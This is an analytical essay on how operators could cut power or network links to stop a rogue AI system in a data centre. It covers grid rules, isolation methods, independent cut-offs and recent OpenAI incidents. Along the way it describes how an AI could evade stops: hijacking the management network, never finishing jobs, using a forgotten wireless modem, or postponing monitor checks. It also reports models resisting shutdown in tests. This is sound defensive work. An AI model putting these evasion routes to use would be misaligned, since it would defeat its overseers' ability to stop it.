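Grid operators already have ways to make large customers use less electricity in a shortage, and officials might hope to use them in an AI emergency.

Texas has the most developed rules for large electricity users, set out in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) attributes the bill to a forecast surge in demand that the state had to manage to keep its grid reliable. The main provisions cover new or expanded connections where a site's total load would exceed 75 MW, a threshold that the state's utility commission may lower. Owners must tell the utility about their backup generators if these can serve at least half of the site's demand and can't export to the grid. In a severe shortage, once other measures have run out, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can have utilities order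 sites with such generators either to run them or to cut their load. Owners will presumably run the generators, which would keep the computing going.

A separate provision comes closer to an off-switch. Utilities must have a protocol for curtailing large customers during a "firm load shed" (forced outages that a grid operator orders when supply can't meet demand), and must install the necessary equipment before the customer connects. The rule applies to customers who connect at transmission voltage after 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Utility Dive summarised it as an obligation on data centres to accept curtailment. So a utility in Texas should soon have a tested way to disconnect a particular new data centre from the grid. But the statute doesn't forbid the site from running on its own power, and an electricity shortage gives no reason to forbid it,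 because the site would no longer be drawing from the grid.

The same law creates a paid programme in which sites of 75 MW or more agree to reduce their demand in emergencies. ERCOT has to give them at least 24 hours' notice, which is too slow to stop an AI system that is causing harm now. The law also lets the utility commission set conditions when it approves a power plant to supply a data centre directly, including that the data centre reduce its load during certain events. This applies only to plants that were already operating on their own in September 2025, so it does not cover a new plant built together with a data centre.

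The US Department of Energy has gone further in encouraging data centres to run on their own power. During a heatwave at the end of June 2026, it authorised the grid operator PJM to order large sites to run their backup generators, as a last resort to avoid cutting off other customers. On 3 July, the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended this authority to 7 July and exempted generators with a critical purpose, such as those at hospitals and emergency call centres. PJM had come close to using the June authority during the evening peak on 2 July. The department wrote that "tens of gigawatts" of backup generation were readily available and largely untapped.

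In an AI emergency, the authorities would want data centres to stop, but this order moves them off the grid so that they can keep working while other customers keep their power. The order has one incidental use: a site that has run its generators during a grid emergency has shown how well its backup works and has burnt some of its fuel.

PJM also proposed a permanent rule, which POWER Magazine reports would have applied to new loads of at least 50 MW entering service after 1 June 2027. According to Utility Dive, large loads that didn't bring new power supplies with them would have had to reduce their demand or switch to on-site generation during shortages. PJM (2026) presented this as a way to connect large loads faster while keeping the grid reliable. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland,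 2026).

The dispute also brought out a practical difficulty with targeting. The Independent Market Monitor for PJM (2026), a watchdog for the region's electricity markets, objected that an earlier version relied on curtailments PJM had neither the authority nor the ability to direct at specific customers. Local utilities manage those. Someone who wanted one particular data centre off the grid would therefore need the company that owns the wires to it, because the regional operator, despite its impressive control room, has no switch for that building. (Whether anyone could lawfully order such a cut because of an AI system is a separate problem.)

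### Energy regulation as a safety lever

Some people who work on AI safety want to use the electricity system to set safety conditions before a site opens, though they grant that a breaker at the substation won't stop a prepared one. They argue that a large AI site needs land, transformers, cooling and usually a grid connection, which are much harder to copy or hide than software. Utilities and regulators approve many of these things long before the first chip arrives. As a condition of approval, they could, for example, require the owner to disclose who will use the site and for what, how long its backup power lasts, and how to shut it down.

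One precedent is a tariff for cryptocurrency miners from Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Québec. It lets the utility make miners cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. So a utility can distinguish one kind of computing from another and put conditions on its supply. These cuts probably do stop the machines, because miners lose only the coins they would have mined during a pause and so have little reason to pay for generators. Companies that sell AI services, however, have promised their customers continuous operation, so they buy backup power.

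NERC's draft rules could also help. According to Wharton, they would define a "computational load site" to include buildings used for AI training and deployment, and would register the owners and operators of sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more. Although the rules weren't written with rogue AI in mind, a register of large sites and their operators would help the authorities find out more quickly whom to call in an emergency.

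A 50 MW threshold leaves out a lot of computing, though. At 227 kW a rack, and with some allowance for cooling, a site just under the limit could hold about 200 of NVIDIA's newest racks, or more than 14,000 accelerators. That would be small for training a frontier model but ample for running many copies of one. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these sites, but also more data centres that have nothing to do with AI. An electricity meter can't tell them apart, because it records only power use, not which model is running or whether it is an AI model at all. Operators would have to disclose what they run, and somebody with the right expertise would have to check it. Utilities don't have this expertise and would probably not want the job.

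Grid regulators want data centres that can leave the grid smoothly in a shortage and keep running on their own, and the Texas law, the federal orders and PJM's plan all make on-site power more useful to owners. But a last-resort way to stop AI systems requires a site that can't keep running once an authorised person has cut it off. If energy regulation develops only with reliability in mind, it may well make physical disconnection harder.

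The two aims are compatible if the safety condition applies to the whole site. A utility or state regulator could refuse to connect a large new data centre until its owner had fitted a control that disconnects the grid supply, generators and batteries together, and had shown that it works. The site could still run on its own power during a heatwave. In an AI emergency, staff could use the control to stop the computers, which the utility can't do from its side. The Texas requirement to install curtailment equipment before connection is a fairly close model, and a site-wide cut-off would also have helped the firefighters at Strasbourg. Fitting the control would cost little while a building is being designed but far more once it is running, so existing sites would be harder to equip.

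Owners could avoid the condition by building in another state or country, or by generating all their own electricity without a grid connection. Generating their own is already attractive where the wait for a connection is long, and a demanding rule would make it more so. In the United States, regulators could cover some of these sites by attaching the same condition to the air-quality permits that large gas turbines and diesel generators need.

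## What does cutting the network achieve if the machines keep running?

Cutting the network leaves an AI system running but keeps its output from reaching anything outside. That may be enough against an agent that is breaking into other organisations' computers, because it does its harm over the network. It also works at a site with backup power, which may have two days of diesel, because generators can't restore a severed fibre connection. But a data centre has several kinds of link, and cutting the wrong one does little or makes matters worse.

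### The links in a data centre

The fastest links connect accelerators within each rack and between racks. During training, each accelerator works on part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others at every step, typically every few seconds. If someone cuts these links, the accelerators stall waiting for data, and the job crashes when it reaches a time limit, often after several minutes. Inference is harder to stop this way, because a model that fits in one rack keeps answering requests without the links between racks. Stopping it would require breaking the links inside the rack, and it would be simpler to switch the rack off.

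A slower data network connects the servers to storage, to the scheduling programs and, through routers, to the outside. If this network is cut, a training job can continue until it needs more data or tries to save a checkpoint. Customers' requests stop at once because they arrive over this network. An agent loses any tool that runs on another machine but can keep working on files stored on its own server.

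Operators use a separate management network to control servers, power equipment and cooling, and can turn a machine on or off from another city. Cutting this network does nothing to the AI system and takes away the operators' remote control, so it is usually better left connected. But if the system has gained access to it, the management network is probably the most dangerous link in the building, because it connects to the cooling and perhaps to the breakers.

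Large sites buy outside fibre from several carriers and bring it in by different routes, so that a single accident can't take them offline. If one fibre fails, the routers automatically send its traffic over another. Isolating a site therefore requires cutting every fibre, including any private ones to the owner's other sites. In a colocation building, the carriers' fibres usually end in a "meet-me room", where short cables join them to each customer's equipment. Staff can isolate one customer there by pulling that customer's cables. This would suit Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case of a firm running a rogue agent in leased space.

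Many sites also have a mobile-phone modem or a satellite dish, so that staff can reach the management network when the fibre fails. These links are slow, but text takes up very little room. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes each:

100 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 3,200 bits per second

A mobile link of 10 megabits a second could carry the output of about 3,000 such agents. It would be far too slow to copy a large model's weights quickly, but an agent acting on outside systems mostly needs to send commands. If staff cut every fibre but forget the mobile modem, an agent that can reach it can still act on those systems.

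| What someone cuts | Training | Inference | An agent acting on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between accelerators | Stops within minutes | Stops only if the model spans the cut | Stops only if its model does |
| Data network | Continues until it needs data or a checkpoint | Stops for lack of requests | Stops, unless it can use the management network |
| Management network | Continues | Continues | Continues, and operators lose their remote controls |
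| One outside fibre of several | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| All outside fibre | Continues, unless the run spans several sites | Stops for outside customers | Stops, unless it can use a wireless link |
| Wireless and satellite links only | Continues | Continues | Continues over the fibre |

### What isolation preserves

A power cut erases the working memory, and isolation keeps it. Investigators can then examine the text the model was processing, the programs an agent had started and any encryption keys it was using. Copying all this takes time, but not an unreasonable amount. NVIDIA's 2026 rack has about 75 terabytes of memory in total. Over a single link of 400 gigabits a second, which moves 50 gigabytes a second, a full copy would take:

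75,000 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per second = 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes

This requires storage that can write at that speed and a working internal data network, which is a reason to cut the outside links first. Few operators are likely to have rehearsed it.

Isolation is also easy to reverse. If the alarm is false, staff can plug the cables back in and resume the service without reloading the model or repeating any training. People should therefore be more willing to order isolation than a power cut when the evidence is weak.

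The disadvantage of leaving the machines running is that an agent could still delete logs, alter files or prepare for the connection to return. Operators can reduce this risk by storing logs on machines the agent can't write to, and by suspending its job in software once they have isolated it. If they can't suspend it, they have to choose between preserving the contents of memory and stopping the computation. Where the harm is serious, they should probably cut the power and lose what is in memory.

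### What isolation leaves in effect

Cutting the network doesn't undo anything the agent has already done outside it. A program it installed on somebody else's server keeps running. A payment it scheduled still goes out, and a cloud machine it rented stays on until somebody cancels it. The isolated agent can't use the passwords it stole, but they still work for anyone else who has them, including another copy of the agent.

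Disconnecting the source of an attack keeps the attacker from coming back during the clean-up, but the victim still has to clean up its own systems, which can be a lot of work. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also advised its users to replace their access tokens.

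Programs inside the isolated site commonly queue messages they can't deliver and try again when the connection returns, so an agent's last instructions might go out seconds after someone plugs the cable back in. Before reconnecting, staff need to empty these queues and cancel the agent's credentials.

### Four degrees of isolation

Operators can also restrict a system's connections before an emergency, but the stricter the restrictions, the less useful work the system can do.

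| Degree | Mechanism | What people must trust | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software filtering | Firewalls and similar programs pass approved traffic and drop the rest | The programs, their settings and every service they allow | Little |
| One-way link | The hardware can send data in only one direction | The device, its installation and whatever handles the data at the far end | Browsing, conversation and anything else that needs a reply |
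| Physically switched link | A relay or optical switch breaks the path on command | The command channel, the switch's controller and the list of links | None until the switch opens, then all outside work |
| Standing air gap | No link exists | Staff, the drives they carry in and the absence of forgotten radios | Remote work, outside customers and live data |

Software filtering is by far the most common method because it is cheap and can block one job without affecting others. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a typical use, in which OpenAI was strengthening its network controls to separate higher-risk work from the internet and to prevent one compromised job from giving broader access to the network. But one wrong setting or faulty program can open a path through the filter, and nobody may notice until something uses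 it.

A one-way link, or data diode, physically removes the return path. In the simplest form, a fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Power stations use outward diodes so that engineers can read the instruments from their offices but attackers cannot send commands in. For a dangerous AI system, an inward diode is mostly more useful, because it can supply training data without letting the agent send anything out. An outward diode can deliver logs to a monitoring team, but it also carries whatever the agent writes in them, so its safety depends on the program or person that reads the logs. Installing one diode in each direction restores much of the risk, because the pair forms a two-way connection.

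A physically switched link is the closest network equivalent of a circuit breaker: it stays connected in normal use and disconnects on command. At least one company, Goldilock, sells a remotely operated version. Goldilock's chief executive, Hasek, claims in *The case for physical isolation in data centre security* that the technology is immune to tampering and can disconnect a compromised customer "in milliseconds", using commands sent outside the ordinary network. SC Magazine UK's *Break the Link*, by another Goldilock employee, adds that the hardware has no exploitable code and no IP address (the number computers use to find each other on a network).

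Neither article cites a test by anyone outside the company, so these remain a vendor's claims. The speed is believable, since relays and optical switches do operate in milliseconds, but it doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. In OpenAI's September incident, the alarm took 15 minutes. The claim about tampering is harder to accept. Hasek also writes that the product integrates with existing security tools. If so, software may well be able to send the command, and an attacker who controlled that software might withhold the command or reverse it. A switch that anyone can open remotely but only a person on site can close would prevent the reversal. A convincing test would give an outside team full control of the servers and the ordinary network, let the team try to keep the link closed or close it again, and check that no other path out remained.

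A standing air gap needs no alarm or command because there is never a link to cut. But the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, is thought to have reached the isolated control systems of an Iranian uranium plant on USB drives. The larger obstacle for AI companies is practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that if AI data centres had no internet connection, researchers would more or less have to work inside them, however remote the site. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026) reports this remark and Adler's doubt that the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company acting alone. An air gap also wouldn't work for a commercial service, because customers couldn't reach the model.

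### Training without the live internet

In 2026, OpenAI models reached the internet from environments meant to restrict their access. On 23 October, the company announced that it would train its frontier models, its most capable ones, without live internet access. Members of the public had apparently already been suggesting something similar. Ammon News quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who complained in September that almost every post on X drew replies asking why the company couldn't just unplug the model.

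During training, OpenAI's models now practise searching, browsing and using web applications on pages that OpenAI has saved and indexed, or on simulated sites, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, this applies to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) of frontier models, and most evaluations also exclude the live web. But OpenAI still needs outside connections to run and monitor its experiments, and says it can't yet physically disconnect the whole infrastructure. Instead, it relies on several layers of protection: sandboxes that limit which files and programs an agent can reach, virtual machines that separate the agent from the host computer, monitoring, and controls at the edge of the network.

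This is mostly software filtering, with a substitute for what the filter blocks. It avoids Adler's objection because it isolates the agent and leaves the researchers connected. It also interferes with useful work less than one might expect, though a model can't learn everything about a site from saved pages if the site changes, requires an account or responds to what a visitor does.

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. The policy is to last until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access. OpenAI now also requires that the boundary around an agent withstand sustained and sophisticated attempts by the agent to breach it. To test this, it gave its own models the source code and settings for its research systems and had them attack an isolated copy. 林 describes some tests that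 assumed an agent had already taken over its host machine and checked whether the surrounding network would still block it. That assumption is sensible, since a barrier that works only while every other barrier holds adds little. The tests found previously unknown software flaws and wrong settings, which OpenAI says it fixed. Finding them is to the company's credit, but it also shows how many faults such a boundary can contain.

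Withholding live access from the start has one clear advantage over cutting it in an emergency, because it doesn't depend on an alarm. The evaluation group METR examined OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July 2026 and found that some monitors ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone the check by continuing to act. METR hasn't assessed the improvements OpenAI says it has made since.

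The restriction applies only to the research stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work (an automatic stop had failed in September). Once a model has passed tests of its behaviour and of the monitors' ability to detect unsafe actions, employees can use it with access to the internet and to company systems. A fault that the tests miss could therefore appear only after the isolation has ended, and the company would then depend on being able to cut the connection quickly.

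### When the network takes the operators with it

Meta, then called Facebook, accidentally disconnected its own data centres on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network connecting the data centres, but the command took down every connection in it. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug. Smaller sites that help the public's computers find Facebook's servers then lost contact with the data centres and, as designed, stopped announcing their addresses to the internet, so nobody could reach these sites even though they were still working.

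Facebook's October 2021 outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard's (2022) conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Most of the difficulty was getting access. The engineers' normal connection to the data centres was down, and so was the out-of-band connection, the separate backup route. Many of the internal tools for diagnosing an outage had also failed because they relied on the same address system as everything else. Facebook had to send people to the buildings. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that digital badges had failed, locking employees out of their offices. Communications of the ACM, relying on news reports, wrote that engineers couldn't get into the data centres at all. Facebook itself said that they got in, but that entry took extra time because the buildings are hard to get into, and that the routers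 and other hardware inside were designed to be difficult to modify.

Operators reported that power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. The servers were still on, but they had much less to do because no requests were coming in. Isolation can therefore idle a lot of equipment that serves customers, but it wouldn't stop a training run with its data on site or an agent with its own task to finish.

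An operator isolating a rogue system could repeat Facebook's mistake. If the staff who understand the system work in another city, cutting all the outside links leaves them unable to see what it is doing while it continues to compute. In that respect isolation can be worse than a power cut, which stops the computation. Operators can prepare by having trained people in the building before anyone cuts the links, fitting doors that open without the company network, and giving the management network an outside line that shares nothing with the main one. But the agent might escape through a permanent outside line. Staff on site could keep that line unplugged and connect it only when they need outside help, after checking that the agent can't reach it.

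Facebook thought its strict security was worth the slower recovery. The case for such security is stronger at an AI company, because a few hours' delay in restoring a dangerous system does no great harm. Facebook regularly runs "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and this practice helped its engineers bring the load back gradually without causing new crashes. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone, so they had not found out in a drill that the emergency route would fail with it.

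## How can the cut-off be kept out of reach of the software it must stop?

A cut-off is out of reach of a data centre's software only if no program on the site can keep the circuit closed or close it again. Most switches that operators use every day don't meet this condition, because they open and close on commands from computers.

### How much of a hardware switch is software

Suppose an operator in another city turns off a server by clicking a button on a web page. A management program checks the operator's password and sends a command over the management network to the server's baseboard management controller, a small computer on the circuit board that stays on even when the server is off. The controller switches off the server's main power. People call this a hardware shutdown because the electricity stops, but it relies on the web page, the password check, the network and the controller's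 own software. Someone who has taken over any of these could block the command, and someone who has taken over the controller could also turn the server back on.

Software can also control the equipment upstream. Many rack distribution units have a network port and can switch individual sockets on command. Large breakers often have a motor for opening and closing them remotely, and an electronic unit whose settings an engineer can change from a laptop. A building management system, the software that runs a building's cooling and power equipment, may control all of these. Even a red button on the wall depends on software if it is wired to a programmable controller whose program has to open the breakers.

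Manufacturers are connecting these systems more closely, for good reasons. NVIDIA (2026) describes how Mission Control, its software for running AI data centres, handles a coolant leak. Staff may need to quickly stop jobs, isolate the wet servers, turn off power circuits and close cooling valves. Mission Control coordinates the server controllers, the program that manages the cluster and the building management system. Operators can set automatic responses for a leak that affects one device, a rack, a row, a room or a whole building.

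An operator could reuse this leak response in an AI emergency. A site that can shut down a row of racks for a leak already has much of what it needs to shut the row down for another reason, and nobody would have to search for the switches, as happened at Strasbourg. But the request to cut the power passes through the same software that manages the AI jobs, so a system that had taken over that software might be able to withhold the request. Leak response is therefore useful as an early measure but poorly suited to being the last resort. NVIDIA writes that such connections must preserve the security boundaries of both sides, which is the right aim, but every added connection makes this harder.

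The handle on the front of a breaker moves the mechanism directly, so no program can stop a person from pulling it.

### A test for independence

Operators can test a cut-off by assuming that the AI system controls every server, account and device on the site's networks, then asking whether each of the five parts that a cut-off needs would still work.

| Part | Its job | A version that fails the test | A version that passes |
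|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Shows that something is wrong | Logs on servers the system can write to | A separate meter or traffic recorder with its own display |
| Decision | Turns the evidence into an order | A monitoring program on the same cluster | A person, or a controller with no link to the cluster |
| Signal path | Carries the order | The management network | A wire used for nothing else |
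| Actuator | Opens the circuit | A breaker that software can close again | A breaker that only a person on site can close |
| Power for the actuator | Moves the contacts | A supply that software can switch off | A spring that someone has already wound |

All five have to pass. People tend to check the actuator, because they can see it, and overlook the sensor. The Stuxnet worm shows why the sensor matters. While it was damaging Iranian centrifuges, it played back recordings of normal readings to the control system. The operators could have stopped the machines at any time, but they didn't know they needed to because their screens showed normal operation.

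Software can't reprogram the person who decides whether to disconnect, but that person usually sees the evidence on a screen. If every screen in the control room shows data from the compromised network, the decision isn't independent of that network. A few crude instruments would help, such as a meter on each outside fibre that shows how much data is leaving. The meter can't show what the data is, but a large flow from a hall that should be sending little is a reason to act.

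Operators will want quick, convenient software stops for ordinary cases, and these can share networks and programs with other systems. But operators also need one complete cut-off, from sensor to power supply, that shares nothing with any other system.

### What machine-safety engineers require

Factory engineers have had to stop dangerous equipment with faulty controls for much longer than AI companies have. Their main international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. The standard doesn't cover data centres, but the categories carry over fairly easily.

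| Category | On a machine | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power from the moving parts immediately | Open the breakers downstream of every battery |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove power | Let jobs save and the load fall, then open the breakers |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | End the job in software and leave the servers running |

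An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the machine powered, so a fault in the controls could set it moving again. OpenAI's Control Room corresponds to category 2, so by the standard's reasoning it is a useful way to stop a job but doesn't qualify as an emergency stop.

Category 1 looks attractive for a data centre because it saves the training run and spares the grid a sudden loss of load. But the delay needs a timer that the site's software can't reach, set to cut the power after, say, 60 seconds whether or not the jobs report that they have finished. Otherwise, a system could prevent the cut by never finishing. A hostile agent could also do considerable harm in a minute, so it would be wise to disconnect the network links at the start of the minute and open the breakers at the end.

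The standard also requires an emergency stop to override every other control. Resetting it must not restart the machine, only allow a restart by a separate action. A typical emergency button stays down when pressed and pushes the electrical contacts apart directly, so even partly welded contacts should separate.

Older editions of IEC 60204-1 allowed only hard-wired electromechanical parts in a category 0 emergency stop. Newer editions also accept programmable controllers that meet strict reliability standards. The newer rule is reasonable for a robot arm, whose faults are accidents. The older rule is probably the better model for stopping an AI system, because a controller that rarely fails by accident could still be vulnerable to a capable attacker.

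Chemical plants and refineries also separate the system that shuts a process down from the one that runs it. An ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures within range, and a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down if they stray too far. IEC 61511, the standard for such safety systems, requires enough separation that a failure of the control system doesn't disable the safety system.

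These engineers also prefer designs that fail to a safe state. In a typical plant, air pressure or an electric current holds a valve in its working position against a spring. If the supply fails or somebody cuts the wire, the spring moves the valve and the process stops. Many nuclear reactors use the same principle for rapid shutdown, known as a SCRAM. An electric current holds the control rods above the core, and when the current stops, the rods fall in.

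Data centre breakers can be opened by a shunt trip or an undervoltage release. A shunt trip opens the breaker when its coil receives current, so a broken wire leaves the breaker closed, possibly without anyone noticing. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when the current stops. Emergency power-off buttons often use shunt trips so that a loose wire can't shut down the room by mistake. This suits an industry that sells continuous service, but it means that a hidden fault can leave the AI system running after someone presses the button.

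The objection to undervoltage releases is that they cause false stops. Suppose a site has 20 halls, and the release circuit in each hall loses its current by accident once in ten years. The site would then lose two halls a year for no reason, which few operators would accept. A common remedy is to give each hall three circuits and open the breakers when any two of them lose current. If each circuit fails once in ten years and staff repair it within a day, the expected rate of false stops is:

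20 halls × 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/365 = 0.0033 a year, or one in about 300 years

The 6 is the number of ways one of the three circuits can fail while another is waiting for repair. The calculation assumes the circuits fail independently, which is optimistic if, for instance, all three run through the same duct.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the nuclear SCRAM as one model for AI "circuit-breakers", which are automatic interventions that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. The paper recommends them for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise. It favours a planned series of escalating measures, with proper authorisation, against a system that is deliberately undermining human control, because an intelligent opponent adapts to each response.

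This distinction makes sense for drastic measures such as shutting down a country's networks, but it seems less helpful inside one building. Staff may not know in the first few minutes whether they are dealing with an accident or a hostile system, and the same breaker stops both. The quick reset needs more care, since it suits an accident but could help a hostile system. Gruetzemacher makes the related point that lifting containment before removing the threat leaves everyone in the same danger as before.

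Separation can also be weaker in practice than it looks on a drawing. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to interfere with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant had the right general kind of safety system, but the attackers could reach its controllers from other computers and change the programs they ran. The controllers were designed to fail safe, so they shut the process down when they detected a fault, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. If the attackers had made fewer mistakes, there might have been no shutdown and no warning. A button wired directly to a breaker isn't open to this kind of attack because it has no program to change.

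### How often two stops fail together

The reason to have two stops is that one may work when the other fails. Suppose a software stop and a power cut-off each fail on 1% of the occasions when people need them. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that a tenth of each stop's failures come from a cause that disables both, for example a broken management network that carries both commands. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that both stops fail now has two parts:

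Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Separate causes at the same time: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

Total: 0.00108, or about 0.11%

If a tenth of each stop's failures come from a shared cause, the two stops are about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for more than nine in ten of these double failures, so adding a third stop that depends on the same network hardly helps.

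| Arrangement | Chance that every stop fails |
|---|---|
| One stop | 1% |
| Two stops, fully independent | 0.01% |
| Two stops, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% |
| Three stops, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.10% |
| Two stops, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.06% |

An operator who can afford only one improvement should give the cut-off its own wiring rather than buy another switch that uses the old network.

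A fault at OpenAI shows how one cause can disable several machines that look like backups for one another. A software safeguard called a circuit breaker had paused some scheduling operations, but other programs kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the circuit breaker released, the queued changes all took effect at once and removed several inference engines from service. Service was poor for about 30 minutes. Nothing dangerous happened, but the trouble came from releasing a safeguard, a step that the emergency-stop rules carefully control.

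The 1% figure also depends on how often somebody tests the cut-off. Suppose a cut-off has a 2% chance each year of developing a hidden fault. With a yearly test, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the cut-off is broken on a given day is about 1%. With a test every five years it is about 5%, and with a monthly test it is less than 0.1%.

Data centres can test breakers often where each rack has two feeds, because staff can open one breaker while the other feed carries the load, and customers don't notice. Chemical plants similarly test a safety valve by moving it part of the way without stopping the flow. But testing one breaker at a time doesn't show that the whole hall loses power when all the breakers open, and staff would find a forgotten rack battery only in a full test. The least disruptive time for a full test is before the hall takes its first job.

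All of this assumes that the stops fail by chance. An AI system trying to stay on would look for anything the two stops have in common, and it could wait to misbehave until both were out of order. People also turn to the last resort only after the software stop has failed. If the AI system caused that failure, it has probably gained access to something it shouldn't have, and the cut-off's chance of failing then may be far higher than 1%.

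Suppose there is a 5% chance that a misbehaving system has taken over a network that both stops need. The chance that both fail becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00108 = 0.051, or 5.1%

This is nearly 50 times the previous figure. Nobody has a good estimate for the 5%, which may be much too high for present systems or too low for later ones. But the result depends almost entirely on that number and hardly at all on the quality of the breakers. If the cut-off doesn't use that network, this route to a double failure disappears. The system would then have to deceive or persuade people, which wiring can't prevent.

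### The software stops in use

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run manually. The incident lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes by TechSpot's timings.

OpenAI already had a rule that should have ended it sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company's new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the training run immediately. In September the alert came within 15 minutes, so unless staff wrongly dismissed it, the rule required a pause by about 45 minutes, two hours before the actual stop. Both the automatic stop and the procedure backing it up seem to have failed on the same day. A breaker wouldn't have helped unless somebody had decided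 to open it, so how that decision is made needs as much attention as the wiring.

Control Room is much faster, with a limit of 35 seconds. OpenAI says Control Room connects every research job that runs a model, including agents used in training and evaluation as well as data processing. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI now refuses requests in all its frontier research jobs when Control Room fails, and is extending this to other research. The models it offers to the public run on a more centralised system with its own emergency procedures.

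Control Room refuses requests by default, much as a fail-safe valve closes when it loses air pressure. It still doesn't pass the independence test, because its sensors are monitoring models, its signal path is a network, and its actuator is the inference engine. It can also stop only jobs that ask for permission, so it couldn't stop a copy of the weights running on the company's hardware under a program that never asked. These limits are no reason to avoid using it every day, and a stop with so little downside is more likely to be used early.

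OpenAI also offers monitoring to outside developers who build agents on its models. Its guide for them, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern. When the system blocks a request, the developer receives an alert with a "request_paused" field. OpenAI says that even a value of true doesn't confirm that execution stopped or that the agent's earlier actions were reversed, so the developer has to check.

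This honest documentation points to a general weakness of software stops, which is that a record of a stop order doesn't show that the machine stopped. Industrial safety relays deal with this using an extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that shows whether they have opened. The equivalent in a data centre is a meter on the side of the breaker that should lose power when it opens.

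| Software stop | What sets it off | Time to stop | If the stop itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automatic shutdown, 20 September 2026 | A monitoring alert | It didn't work | The run continues until a person intervenes, about two and a half hours in this case |
| OpenAI's August 2026 rule | An alert that staff can't dismiss | About 30 minutes after the alert | The run continues |
| Control Room | A person or a monitoring model | Up to 35 seconds after the decision | The inference engine refuses all requests |
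| Monitoring for outside developers | A monitor running alongside the agent | Possibly after the harmful action | The developer has to find out and stop the agent |

### The case for putting safeguards in hardware

TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports on a keynote speech in which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued that much of today's safety work is in software and relies on assumptions about hardware that nobody has secured: "It assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." Ho argued that because the models are devious, a hardware engineer should make sure this is possible. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down, even when researchers explicitly told them to allow the shutdown.

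Ho proposed real-time kill switches built into AI clusters, hardware measurements that reveal abnormal behaviour, and protected paths for running programs on the processors. In Ho's view, constant monitoring should be a feature of the hardware, not just a tool for finding bugs.

Ho is right that the assumption needs checking, and the warning carries more weight coming from someone who buys and designs the machines. But building a switch into the hardware doesn't make it independent. If a kill switch inside a cluster takes its commands over the management network, software on that network may be able to reach it. The measurements are similarly exposed if they come from chips whose internal software the AI system might alter. Independence depends on which programs can reach each part, so a plain breaker in a cupboard may be more independent than a sophisticated circuit next to the processor.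 The circuit could be more precise, though, stopping one group of accelerators while the rest of the hall keeps working.

The most thorough published design comes from *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a workshop paper by computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a program that runs other programs in separate compartments and controls what they can reach. Its design assumes that the AI model it runs may be trying to escape. It divides the machine's processor cores into two groups, one for the model's programs and one for the hypervisor, and the model's cores have no electrical connection to the hypervisor's memory. Any request to use a network, a drive or an accelerator goes through the hypervisor, which can log or block it.

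Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally, through the hypervisor | Nothing to reverse |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts or logs more of what goes in and out | Yes, by command |
| Severed | The model loses all connections, but its cores stay on for inspection | Yes, by command |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect | Yes, by reconnecting them |
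| Decapitation | The same, with physical damage to the cables | Only by replacing the cables |
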